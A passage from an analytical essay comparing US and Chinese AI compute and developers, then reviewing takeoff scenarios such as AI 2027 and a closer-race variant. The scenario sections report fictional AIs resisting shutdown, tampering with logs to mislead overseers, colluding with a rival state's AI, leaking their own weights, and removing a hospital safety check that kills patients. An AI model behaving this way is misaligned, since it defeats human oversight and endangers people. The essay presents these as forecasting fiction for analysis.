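| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world total was about 20 million, so China's share is 7 percent if we count only legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, 9 percent if we add smuggled chips, and 14 percent if we also add chips abroad. Epoch's 10 percent is close to the middle figure, as expected, because both exclude chips in other countries. A second ChinaTalk writer, who had not consulted the first, worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits, however, that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

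American export controls caused this odd mixture of sources. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 until the United States restricted it in October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the United States restricted those as well, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the calculating power of its best chip at the time. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for answering users' requests. The standard unit therefore understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

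Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the compute in China would be smuggled. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

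ChinaTalk is least sure about compute abroad, the largest category. Much of this compute is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. A count by location assigns those chips to Malaysia even when a Chinese company is using them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models there, because data takes too long to travel. That seems a weak reason, since a whole training run can take place inside one foreign data centre. The bigger problem is that other governments can cut off their access. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's report, says that on 31 May 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to any chip buyer with a Chinese parent company.

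Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million, would be 24 percent of the world total, a third of the American share.

### Chips made in China

Washington cannot cut off the chips China makes itself, but China makes few of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia should sell 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by this measure, and only 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as an H100.

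The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of Korean memory, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, it would reach only 11 percent. CFR made more generous assumptions about Huawei's production but reached a similar conclusion, estimating it at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

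Some of the chips counted as Chinese were partly foreign too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that illicit production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese-made chips. The estimates may differ because many of the parts TSMC made had not yet been fitted with memory, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

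China's biggest projects look small beside American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese chips can nevertheless train very large models. Meituan says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said this would have been inconceivable when the controls began. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds the claim feasible given the model's size, its training data and the chips' memory, though nobody outside Meituan can verify it. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips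 for their most important training runs.

Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, used for much of a year, could support the development of a model like Kimi K3. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to include about 320,000 of the version best suited to training. That would be enough for at least three such projects if all the chips went to development, but customers will want many of them to run models. Chinese production can therefore probably support a few developers who follow the leaders, but it cannot give them as much computing power as American developers have.

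A change in American policy could alter these figures faster than Huawei can. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in China. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies had to wait several months to order any, and then could do so only for specific institutions and uses. IFP, an American policy institute, calculated that unrestricted sales would cut the American compute advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and which number format its developers used.

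### Compute and money by developer

A country's total can combine the resources of several competing developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. Epoch has no comparable estimates for Chinese developers yet, so the table lists other indicators of their resources. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

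| Developer | Compute in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | $16 billion spent on compute in 2025, about $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Funded by Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | About $6.5 billion spent on compute in 2025, about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
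| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Funded by Meta's other businesses |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Funded by SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Huawei chips, plus Nvidia chips | $7.4 billion raised in June 2026, reportedly $15 billion more in October |
| Moonshot | Not covered | $3.5 billion raised in July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Funded by Alibaba's other businesses |
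| Z.ai | Not covered | $105 million revenue and $680 million loss in 2025 |
| MiniMax | Not covered | $79 million revenue and $250 million loss in 2025 |

The spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and are based partly on press reports. Anthropic's 2025 figure is 40 percent of OpenAI's, the ratio Epoch gives. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax are in an April 2026 Fortune article.

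The effective number for the five American developers is 4.5. The intervals are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other work. Even if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at the bottom of theirs, the effective number would still be 3.6.

Adding the Chinese developers takes some guesswork. If five of them equally split half of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk's figure), each would have 280,000, less than half as much as SpaceXAI, and N for all ten developers would be 6.5. If China instead put all 2.8 million into a single project, N would be 4.9, and the project would have 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI had in December 2025. Such a project would be hard to run on slower chips spread across many places, and it would take compute away from everything else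 in China. But it would put one Chinese developer in the same class as the American leaders, even though the United States has several times as much compute as China.

The financial gap is at least as wide. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

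Chinese developers raised much more money in 2026. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June, in a round that valued it at more than $50 billion. Most of the investors got no voting rights, but a state-backed AI fund did, which gives the Chinese government a formal say in the company. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported another round in October, worth $15 billion, but *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) said on the same day that it was not yet final. DeepSeek wants much of the money for computing power and is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. But $15 billion would cover less than four months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, and Anthropic raised twice as much in one round in February.

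A near-frontier model needs much less compute than these fleets provide. Cunningham estimates that the main training run for Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, assuming that Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan did. In theory, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do that in about five days. ChinaTalk counts a chip of that generation as roughly 2.5 H100s, so these chips equal about 125,000 H100s, or 7 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The main run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, because developers also test designs and train smaller versions. Even so, Moonshot could build a model close to the leaders' with a small fraction of their hardware. The leaders use the rest of their chips to serve far more customers and run far more experiments.

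The American figures count the chips that companies use, not the ones they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of theirs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, and it rents some of that to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year. If a pole has to own its resources, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is one. Long contracts and high revenue are a reasonable substitute for ownership, but both companies still depend on suppliers that compete with them.

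### Developers within a year of the frontier

Compute shares are a weak indicator of which companies have good models, so counting developers by results is also useful. The table lists developers for which there is reasonable evidence that their best model of 2026 trailed the public frontier by less than about a year.

| Country | Developer | Release of its best model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
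| United States | Anthropic | Closed | Led in early December 2026 |
| United States | OpenAI | Closed | Five index points behind Anthropic in October |
| United States | Google | Closed | Five index points behind Anthropic in October |
| United States | Meta | Closed in April, open version in October | Muse Spark somewhat behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| United States | Amazon | Open | Ergo about six months behind |
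| China | Moonshot | Open | Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months behind |
| China | Z.ai | Open | GLM-5.2 three to six months behind |
| China | DeepSeek | Open | V4 Pro two to eight months behind |
| China | Alibaba | Some open, some closed | A July model reportedly weeks behind |

The evidence for Alibaba is the weakest. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks, but Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

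Another six developers may belong on the list. SpaceXAI has the computing power, and the American start-up Thinking Machines has trained a trillion-parameter model. In China, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan all have large models of their own. MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the six Chinese companies with models in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-July 2026, according to Fortune, but customers choose models for their low prices as well as their quality. The evidence is fairly good for nine developers, and there may be fifteen in all, every one of them American or Chinese.

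The count depends heavily on the cut-off. A three-month cut-off would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and perhaps Alibaba. The count also depends on open releases, since some of these developers might fall behind if the others stopped publishing.

### Mistral, the Gulf states and other middle powers

There is no comparable evidence for a developer in any other country. Mistral in France trains its own models, but a chart that Poleg made from Epoch's database in August 2026 shows that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. The database includes only models whose compute Epoch could estimate, but a European developer with frontier-sized training runs would be hard to miss. Mistral is therefore better described as an independent developer than as a pole. The same is true of the Korean companies in their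 government's national programme.

The Gulf states have money and energy, but they need American permission to buy chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, wants Washington to set standards that lead emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* similarly recommends an American framework for AI infrastructure abroad. Large data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would raise the Gulf's share of compute when counted by location, but Washington would keep much control over them. Malaysia is in a similar position. Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, describe it as a critical point in the diversion of American chips to China, which gives it some bargaining power but not a frontier model.

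These countries can still download open weights, and Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms. That control covers the model it already has, but not the next one if Moonshot and DeepSeek stop publishing weights.

Grogan also argues that training at huge scale gives no lasting advantage. The evidence includes R1's low reported training cost, which excludes earlier research, and OpenAI's use of less compute for the first stage of training GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and much of it went to experiments and later stages of training.

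Yet Grogan may be right that a wealthy state could afford to become a follower. At Epoch's rough price of $40,000 per chip, the 50,000 Nvidia chips in Cunningham's example would cost about $2 billion, plus buildings and power. Even with five or ten times as much computing for experiments, one cluster of that size could finish the work in a couple of months. France, Saudi Arabia or South Korea could pay for that. They would still need export licences, good training data and researchers who know how to build such a model. They would also have to repeat the effort every few months to keep up.

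### Two poles, several or one

Segal's case for a bipolar world is strongest for complete national industries. Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier, large domestic markets, many top researchers and their own chip designers. All nine developers listed above come from one of the two. The argument's weak point is that China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States.

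That weakness is the main argument for a structure nearer to unipolar. CFR's article about Huawei says that closing the gap with Nvidia is virtually impossible and that China's chip shortage will get worse, though it doesn't use the word "unipolar". Epoch's forecasts for 2028 support this. Epoch also thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and quotes the head of Z.ai as saying that the gap between the two countries' AI may be widening. But the American total combines competing companies, and Washington directly controls very little of it. In fiscal 2025 the government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence, while private American investment in AI in 2024 was over $109 billion, according to Segal.

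Chatham House expects the race to become multipolar if current trends continue, though it calls this forecast speculative. It points to rising defence budgets, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces, governments' wish to depend less on foreign suppliers, and doubts about whether frontier spending will pay off. A fall in AI investment could shift attention to cheaper open models, which more countries can build on. Chatham House agrees that the United States and China firmly lead frontier AI. The multipolar world it describes is mostly one in which more countries sell and use AI, especially for defence, which could happen without a third country training a frontier model.

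Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. People who count chips find one dominant country, people who count countries with near-frontier models find two, and people who count companies find between four and fifteen. Counting governments that can run a good model on their own hardware would give a much higher number. I would give chips the most weight in judging whether one state could pull away from all the others, because they limit both the experiments a country can run and the number of AI systems it can use as researchers. On that basis, the United States and China are the two poles, and the United States is much stronger.

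There is also disagreement about how much compute matters. Epoch thinks efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap at the frontier. Moonshot's results are good evidence against the strongest version of that view, though its models have stayed close to the leaders' best without overtaking them.

The number of companies could also fall. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. If they split that 80 percent equally, the effective number of compute users worldwide would be about three. Epoch calls the calculation naive. Growth that fast would soon require more spending on chips than the economy could support,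 unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

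## Scenarios and forecasts of one lab or several

Counts of chips and developers describe the current competition, but the single-leader prediction is about a takeoff, when present trends would stop being a good guide. Forecasters therefore often explore takeoffs by writing scenarios, which are invented month-by-month histories of the next few years. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which one American company reaches superintelligence in December 2027, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

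### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario can test whether a chain of events is coherent. Writers who have to decide what each company and government does every month soon notice when a step needs a motive or resource that nobody in the story has. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland says, for example, that his team tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving AI's safety problems in two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

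A scenario is weak evidence of how likely its events are. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Lifland says the team chose what it thought most likely for the main points, but puts the chance of one detail, the goals the AI ends up with, at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Always choosing the most likely event also makes the story too calm. It would leave out a shock with a 3 percent chance each month, although the chance of at least one such shock in two years is 52 percent.

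*AI 2027* assumed a single leader. Lifland recalls that when the work began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the simplest assumption was that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting the whole story. Lifland now considers a close race more likely and thinks the team might have foreseen it, since no company had most of the compute. The scenario is therefore more useful for working out what would happen if a takeoff started with one company ahead, and is not evidence that it will start that way.

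### The race in *AI 2027*

The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its American rivals start three to nine months behind, and the strongest Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. The table follows the ending in which nobody slows down. The multiplier is the number of weeks that people working without AI would need to match one week of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms.

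| Date in the story | OpenBrain | Multiplier | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Releases Agent-1 | 1.5 | Several public models match its previous model; one has open weights |
| January–February 2027 | Keeps Agent-2 for its own research | 3 | China steals Agent-2's weights |
| March 2027 | Builds Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 | DeepCent is adapting the stolen model |
| June–July 2027 | Releases only a smaller Agent-3-mini | 10 | American rivals approach OpenBrain's January model |
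| August 2027 | Uses 20% of the world's AI compute | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Builds Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | DeepCent is still two months behind |
| December 2027 | Reaches superintelligence | – | – |

OpenBrain stays ahead because it has the most compute and stops selling its best models. DeepCent gets within two months of it only by theft, and with research on algorithms moving 25 times faster than usual, a two-month gap equals about four years of ordinary research. OpenBrain's American rivals are in a worse position. They ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and the White House draws up a plan to give their data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent.

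Even so, OpenBrain never gets far enough ahead to ignore DeepCent. In Lifland's summary, both endings lead to a deal between the United States and China, which the two sides' AIs arrange and a jointly designed AI enforces. In the ending without a slowdown, both countries' AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the deal serves the AIs instead of the governments. OpenBrain is the leading company almost throughout the story, while the United States and China are both leading states until the AIs take over.

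### Why open models hardly appear

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario for general readers, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why open models barely appear in it. He puts the leading companies a year or two ahead of the best open models and expects that to continue. The takeoff takes about as long, so when the leaders' AI passes human level, open models are only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 and cannot check anybody who has superintelligence. He also expects that once AI becomes good at hacking, companies such as Meta and DeepSeek will come under pressure to stop releasing weights until they can prevent misuse.

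The argument compares open developers' lag with the time between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence, which is nine months in the scenario. Alexander's figure for the lag now looks too long, as most measurements from 2026 put it between two and ten months. Open developers who stayed three months behind would publish their own superhuman programmer in June 2027 and could use it for half a year before superintelligence. If they were eight months behind, they would publish it in November, with only a month left and too late to do much.

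Alexander was mistaken about the lag, which is short today, but his conclusion could still be right for a different reason, such as secrecy or a shortage of compute among open developers. Every lag was measured against a model that outsiders could use or at least test, whereas OpenBrain releases neither Agent-2 nor the full Agent-3. It is also uncertain whether any follower could keep the same lag in months while the leader's research sped up.

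The prediction about hacking has been half right. AI's cyber skills did worry companies and governments early, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches a later Anthropic model on cyber tests.

### Last year's danger as this year's download

Soon after the scenario came out, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ... Don’t Include Open Source AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this treatment of open models was indefensible. Its claim that the scenario never mentions them is slightly overstated, since one open-weight model appears in early 2026, but that model has no effect on later events.

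The post's main concern is that North Korea, or people who deliberately run AI agents without safeguards, could download and use an open model. Slowing down the leading laboratories might increase this danger, because it would lengthen the period in which dangerous open models exist and no superintelligence is available to defend against them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied in the comments that he thought open models would be too weak before 2028 to create a pandemic virus on their own, and that few groups would want to create one. He would be much more concerned if there were evidence of ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. He also wrote that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion is "so long that it means irrelevance."

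The post's author answered with an example from the scenario. In February 2028, in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, a new model can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, anyone could download that ability in February 2029. The author argued that a capability that terrifies its developer one year still deserves a mention the next.

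Kokotajlo answered that by then an army of superintelligences would be working for the economy and the military, would probably find any group building such a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage. He added that in the ending without a slowdown, the leaders would realistically attack any rivals who became a real threat. He said that he was not confident in this and that the team had had little space.

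This works only if superintelligence arrives on schedule and its controllers use it to protect everybody. If the takeoff lasted five years instead of one, several generations of dangerous models could become available to download before any such protection existed. A milder version of this has already happened with hacking. According to Anthropic, the open model GLM-5.3 took only five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build a complete attack. Kokotajlo doesn't explain in his replies who would handle this problem in the years before superintelligence.

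The dispute has little bearing on whether there will be a single leader, because open models could endanger everyone and still be much weaker than the leader's. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that reasoning training turned out to be cheap to copy. About $4,500 of fine-tuning made one tiny open model competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics. If the next big advance is as simple, one good paper could show everybody how to add it to a mid-sized open model. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the important advances come from thousands of AI researchers working in secret on enormous clusters, and followers get the details only through spies. Whether there is a single leader depends at least as much on which kind of advance comes next as on the present lag.

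### Three American companies a month apart

In January 2026, AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a version of its scenario with a closer race. Steven Veld wrote it with advice from Kokotajlo and Lifland. In this version, OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are one month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. Veld also changed the scenario so that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

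Competition first leads the companies to release strong agents that the original OpenBrain would have kept to itself, because they need customers and investors. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four patients die. Congress then requires the companies to hand over their weights for national security tests. The public and the government understand what AI can do earlier than in the original story, which Veld thinks reduces the danger, although the companies also have more reason to neglect safety.

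OpenBrain's lead grows over the summer anyway. In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph to compete with OpenBrain, giving NeuroMorph's shareholders 40 percent of the combined company. The president then orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's best models to examine each other, using each other's logs and memories. This kind of check requires at least two companies with models good enough to do it. Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and casts suspicion on the Elaris model, Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous, but the White House considers the evidence strong enough to shut Agent-4 down.

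By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal its weights and has allied with DeepCent's AI, briefly putting China in the lead. The president responds by forcing OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to Elaris. On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks its weights onto Hugging Face and dozens of other sites.

The leak has the same effect as an open release, except that the model is at the frontier instead of months behind it. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4. The model makes them more dangerous and gives them some bargaining power, but they know that the United States will still leave them behind because it has so much more compute. Veld's story thus agrees with the evidence on real open models, since a country that lacks the hardware to develop the next model does not become a pole by downloading even the best current one.

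The outcome still narrows to a few actors. The three American companies effectively become one before the end of 2027, and three AIs make the final bargain. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. A new AI, Consensus-1, runs on most of the world's chips and enforces the deal. Veld tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but ran into problems with both. Veld was surprised that the final version ended so close to the original.

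This is weak evidence that a close race ends the same way. Veld took Consensus-1 and the fast takeoff from *AI 2027*. The final leak comes from Agent-4's resistance, which Veld added separately, so we can learn little from it about the effect of having more companies. Kokotajlo also found the political upheaval "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although he has often seen similar events in exercises where people act out the race.

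In the mergers, Elaris wins because the government chooses it, even though OpenBrain had been ahead in research. Lifland similarly says in the AXRP interview that if several companies have models of about the same strength and the government favours one of them, that company can probably crush the others. A political decision could therefore leave a country with one leading company even if it began the takeoff with several equal ones, and there were only two leading countries to begin with.

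In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, several developers remain only because of a treaty, and the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the scenario's recommendation of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Kokotajlo wants those companies to be open about everything except their weights, so that outsiders can check their work without being able to copy the model. The group recommends this plan to governments but doesn't predict that they will follow it.

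### Building on the leader's newest model

The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned whether AI that improves itself would favour the leader. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. It would have spent far less on research than OpenAI and might even finish first.

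This goes further than distillation because Whitfill's follower uses the model it rents to do research, and could build a better one. A contract could forbid this, but it would be hard to enforce because an AI company's programming requests look much like any other software company's.

The usual reply is that the leader would not sell GPT-8. It could keep the best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, a model that excels at one narrow job, or only the products that its AI designs. It could also sell the best model in small quantities. Limiting sales this way might be enough to protect its lead, because research on the scale of these scenarios takes an enormous amount of AI labour. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, and no supplier has to rent that many to a competitor. Alexander expects companies to release few models during a takeoff anyway, because they would rather use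 the compute to go faster.

Withholding a model costs money, however, and is harder to afford in a close race. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only two months later it put Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on public sale. Lifland also expects a smaller gap between internal and public models when the race is close. Whitfill's objection is therefore strongest when several companies are already level, since each has to sell its best model to keep its customers and the others can learn from it. A company that is six months ahead can sell an older model and still have the best product on the market, so both close races and large leads may tend to last.

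Open weights would help Whitfill's follower because nobody could limit how many copies of the model it ran. But the model would be months behind the leader's, and the follower would need its own chips. Stealing the newest weights would avoid the lag but not the need for chips, and theft is how DeepCent stays in the race in both fictional versions.

### Predictions against the record

The most influential forecast of widening gaps in the AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that the leading labs were making nearly all the progress on frontier algorithms and had stopped publishing it. The essay predicted "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models.

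By December 2026 the models had not diverged in any of these ways. In October, three American companies and Moonshot were within five index points of one another, and the average gap between closed and open models on Epoch AI's index barely changed between its 2025 and 2026 studies. Secrecy gave less protection than Aschenbrenner expected, because rivals soon had reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. But the United States and China still differ enormously in compute.

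Reviewers agree that the fading of open models was one of the worst forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude check the main claims and concluded that Aschenbrenner underestimated how well open models would do and how much China would innovate. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), also written with a lot of help from Claude, grades eight predictions. It marks three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and only the fading of open models as wrong. That grade would return to "open" if open models lagged by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row.

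A reader of the scorecard objected that investors would not invest so heavily in the leading companies if their lead were worthless. The scorecard's author replied that investors may be right that these companies will reach each capability first, but wrong if they expect it to stay scarce. The distinction is fair, but a takeoff might make even a short period of scarcity decisive. Aschenbrenner expected the intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, so the period when divergence would matter most has not begun.

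The essay was much more accurate about the speed of progress. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits it with predicting that models would soon master GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and with pointing out early that electricity would limit new data centres. Similarly, the 2026 part of *AI 2027* was close in its forecasts of resources but wrong about how the competitors would be organised.

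| Forecast for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| American rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | OpenAI and Google were five index points behind Anthropic in October |
| China's best developer is about six months behind in the middle of the year | One to six months behind in July, depending on the index |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | 7–14%, depending on which chips count |
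| The leader spends $40 billion on compute | OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion |
| The leader earns $35 billion | Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion in August |
| China starts to merge its AI developers in the middle of the year | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still compete and raise money separately |

The last row matters most for the number of leaders. DeepCent can compete with OpenBrain only because the Chinese government gives it half of the country's compute by early 2027 and nearly all of it by August. In reality, China's compute remains divided among rival labs.

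Forecasts that a Chinese or open model would catch up completely have also failed so far, including Dborin's prediction that the lag would be zero by 3 December. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* asks whether a Chinese laboratory will take first place on a major leaderboard and hold it. Kimi K3 took first place in July, but on a narrower leaderboard for website code. Forecasters have been too quick to expect either a runaway leader or a tie, while the lag has mostly stayed at several months.

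Anthropic has published two scenarios for competition between the United States and China in 2028. It argues that the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops the evasion of chip controls and the distillation of American models. That would be two to four times China's lag of about six months on Epoch's index. Anthropic has long favoured these policies and would benefit from them. If Lambert is right about how the best Chinese laboratories work, distillation bans would have little effect on them, which makes a 24-month lead hard to believe without a takeoff.

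### How long a takeoff might take

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming. To get such figures, the team estimated how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. If people would need three years and AI made them five times as fast, the step would take about seven months. Lifland says the number of human years was especially hard to estimate. The method assumed that the company would get no more chips during the takeoff.

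The AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with its *AI Futures Model*, which allows for growth in compute and assumes that each new improvement is harder to find. In Lifland's simplified version, two numbers, M and β, determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Making software ten times as efficient produces better AI researchers, which multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M. The next tenfold improvement requires 10 to the power β times as much accumulated research. If β is 1, effort must grow tenfold to keep the pace steady. If M is 1.2, it grows almost 16-fold, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. If M is 0.8, it grows only about sixfold, and progress slows down unless the company adds chips.

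Nobody knows which case is correct. The team estimates M partly by asking researchers how much better the best person at a company is at choosing experiments than the typical person, and sets β to fit the past decade of AI progress. Small changes to these numbers can lengthen a takeoff from months to many years.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of two years from fully automated programming to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. The forecast dates have moved. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything went from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's was about 2035. These changes followed a year in which measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

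Lifland gave those figures early in 2026 and already suspected that they were too late. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January, and by early March the one about the length of software tasks AI could complete looked too cautious. In July, *AI 2040* put superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene. But the single-leader prediction depends on how quickly AI improves after it automates research, and that improvement could be slow even if automation comes next year.

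People who expect a slow takeoff usually point to two limits, which Alexander describes but does not find convincing. AI researchers would still need compute for experiments, and superintelligent machines would still have to wait for factories and permits. If both limits are severe, takeoff lasts for decades, as AI improves a little, automates a bit more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the results to improve again. The *AI 2027* team responded to the compute argument by surveying AI researchers, most of whom said that many AI assistants would make their work somewhat faster even with no extra compute. Their answers are a reason to expect some acceleration, but "somewhat faster" is much less than a multiplier of 50.

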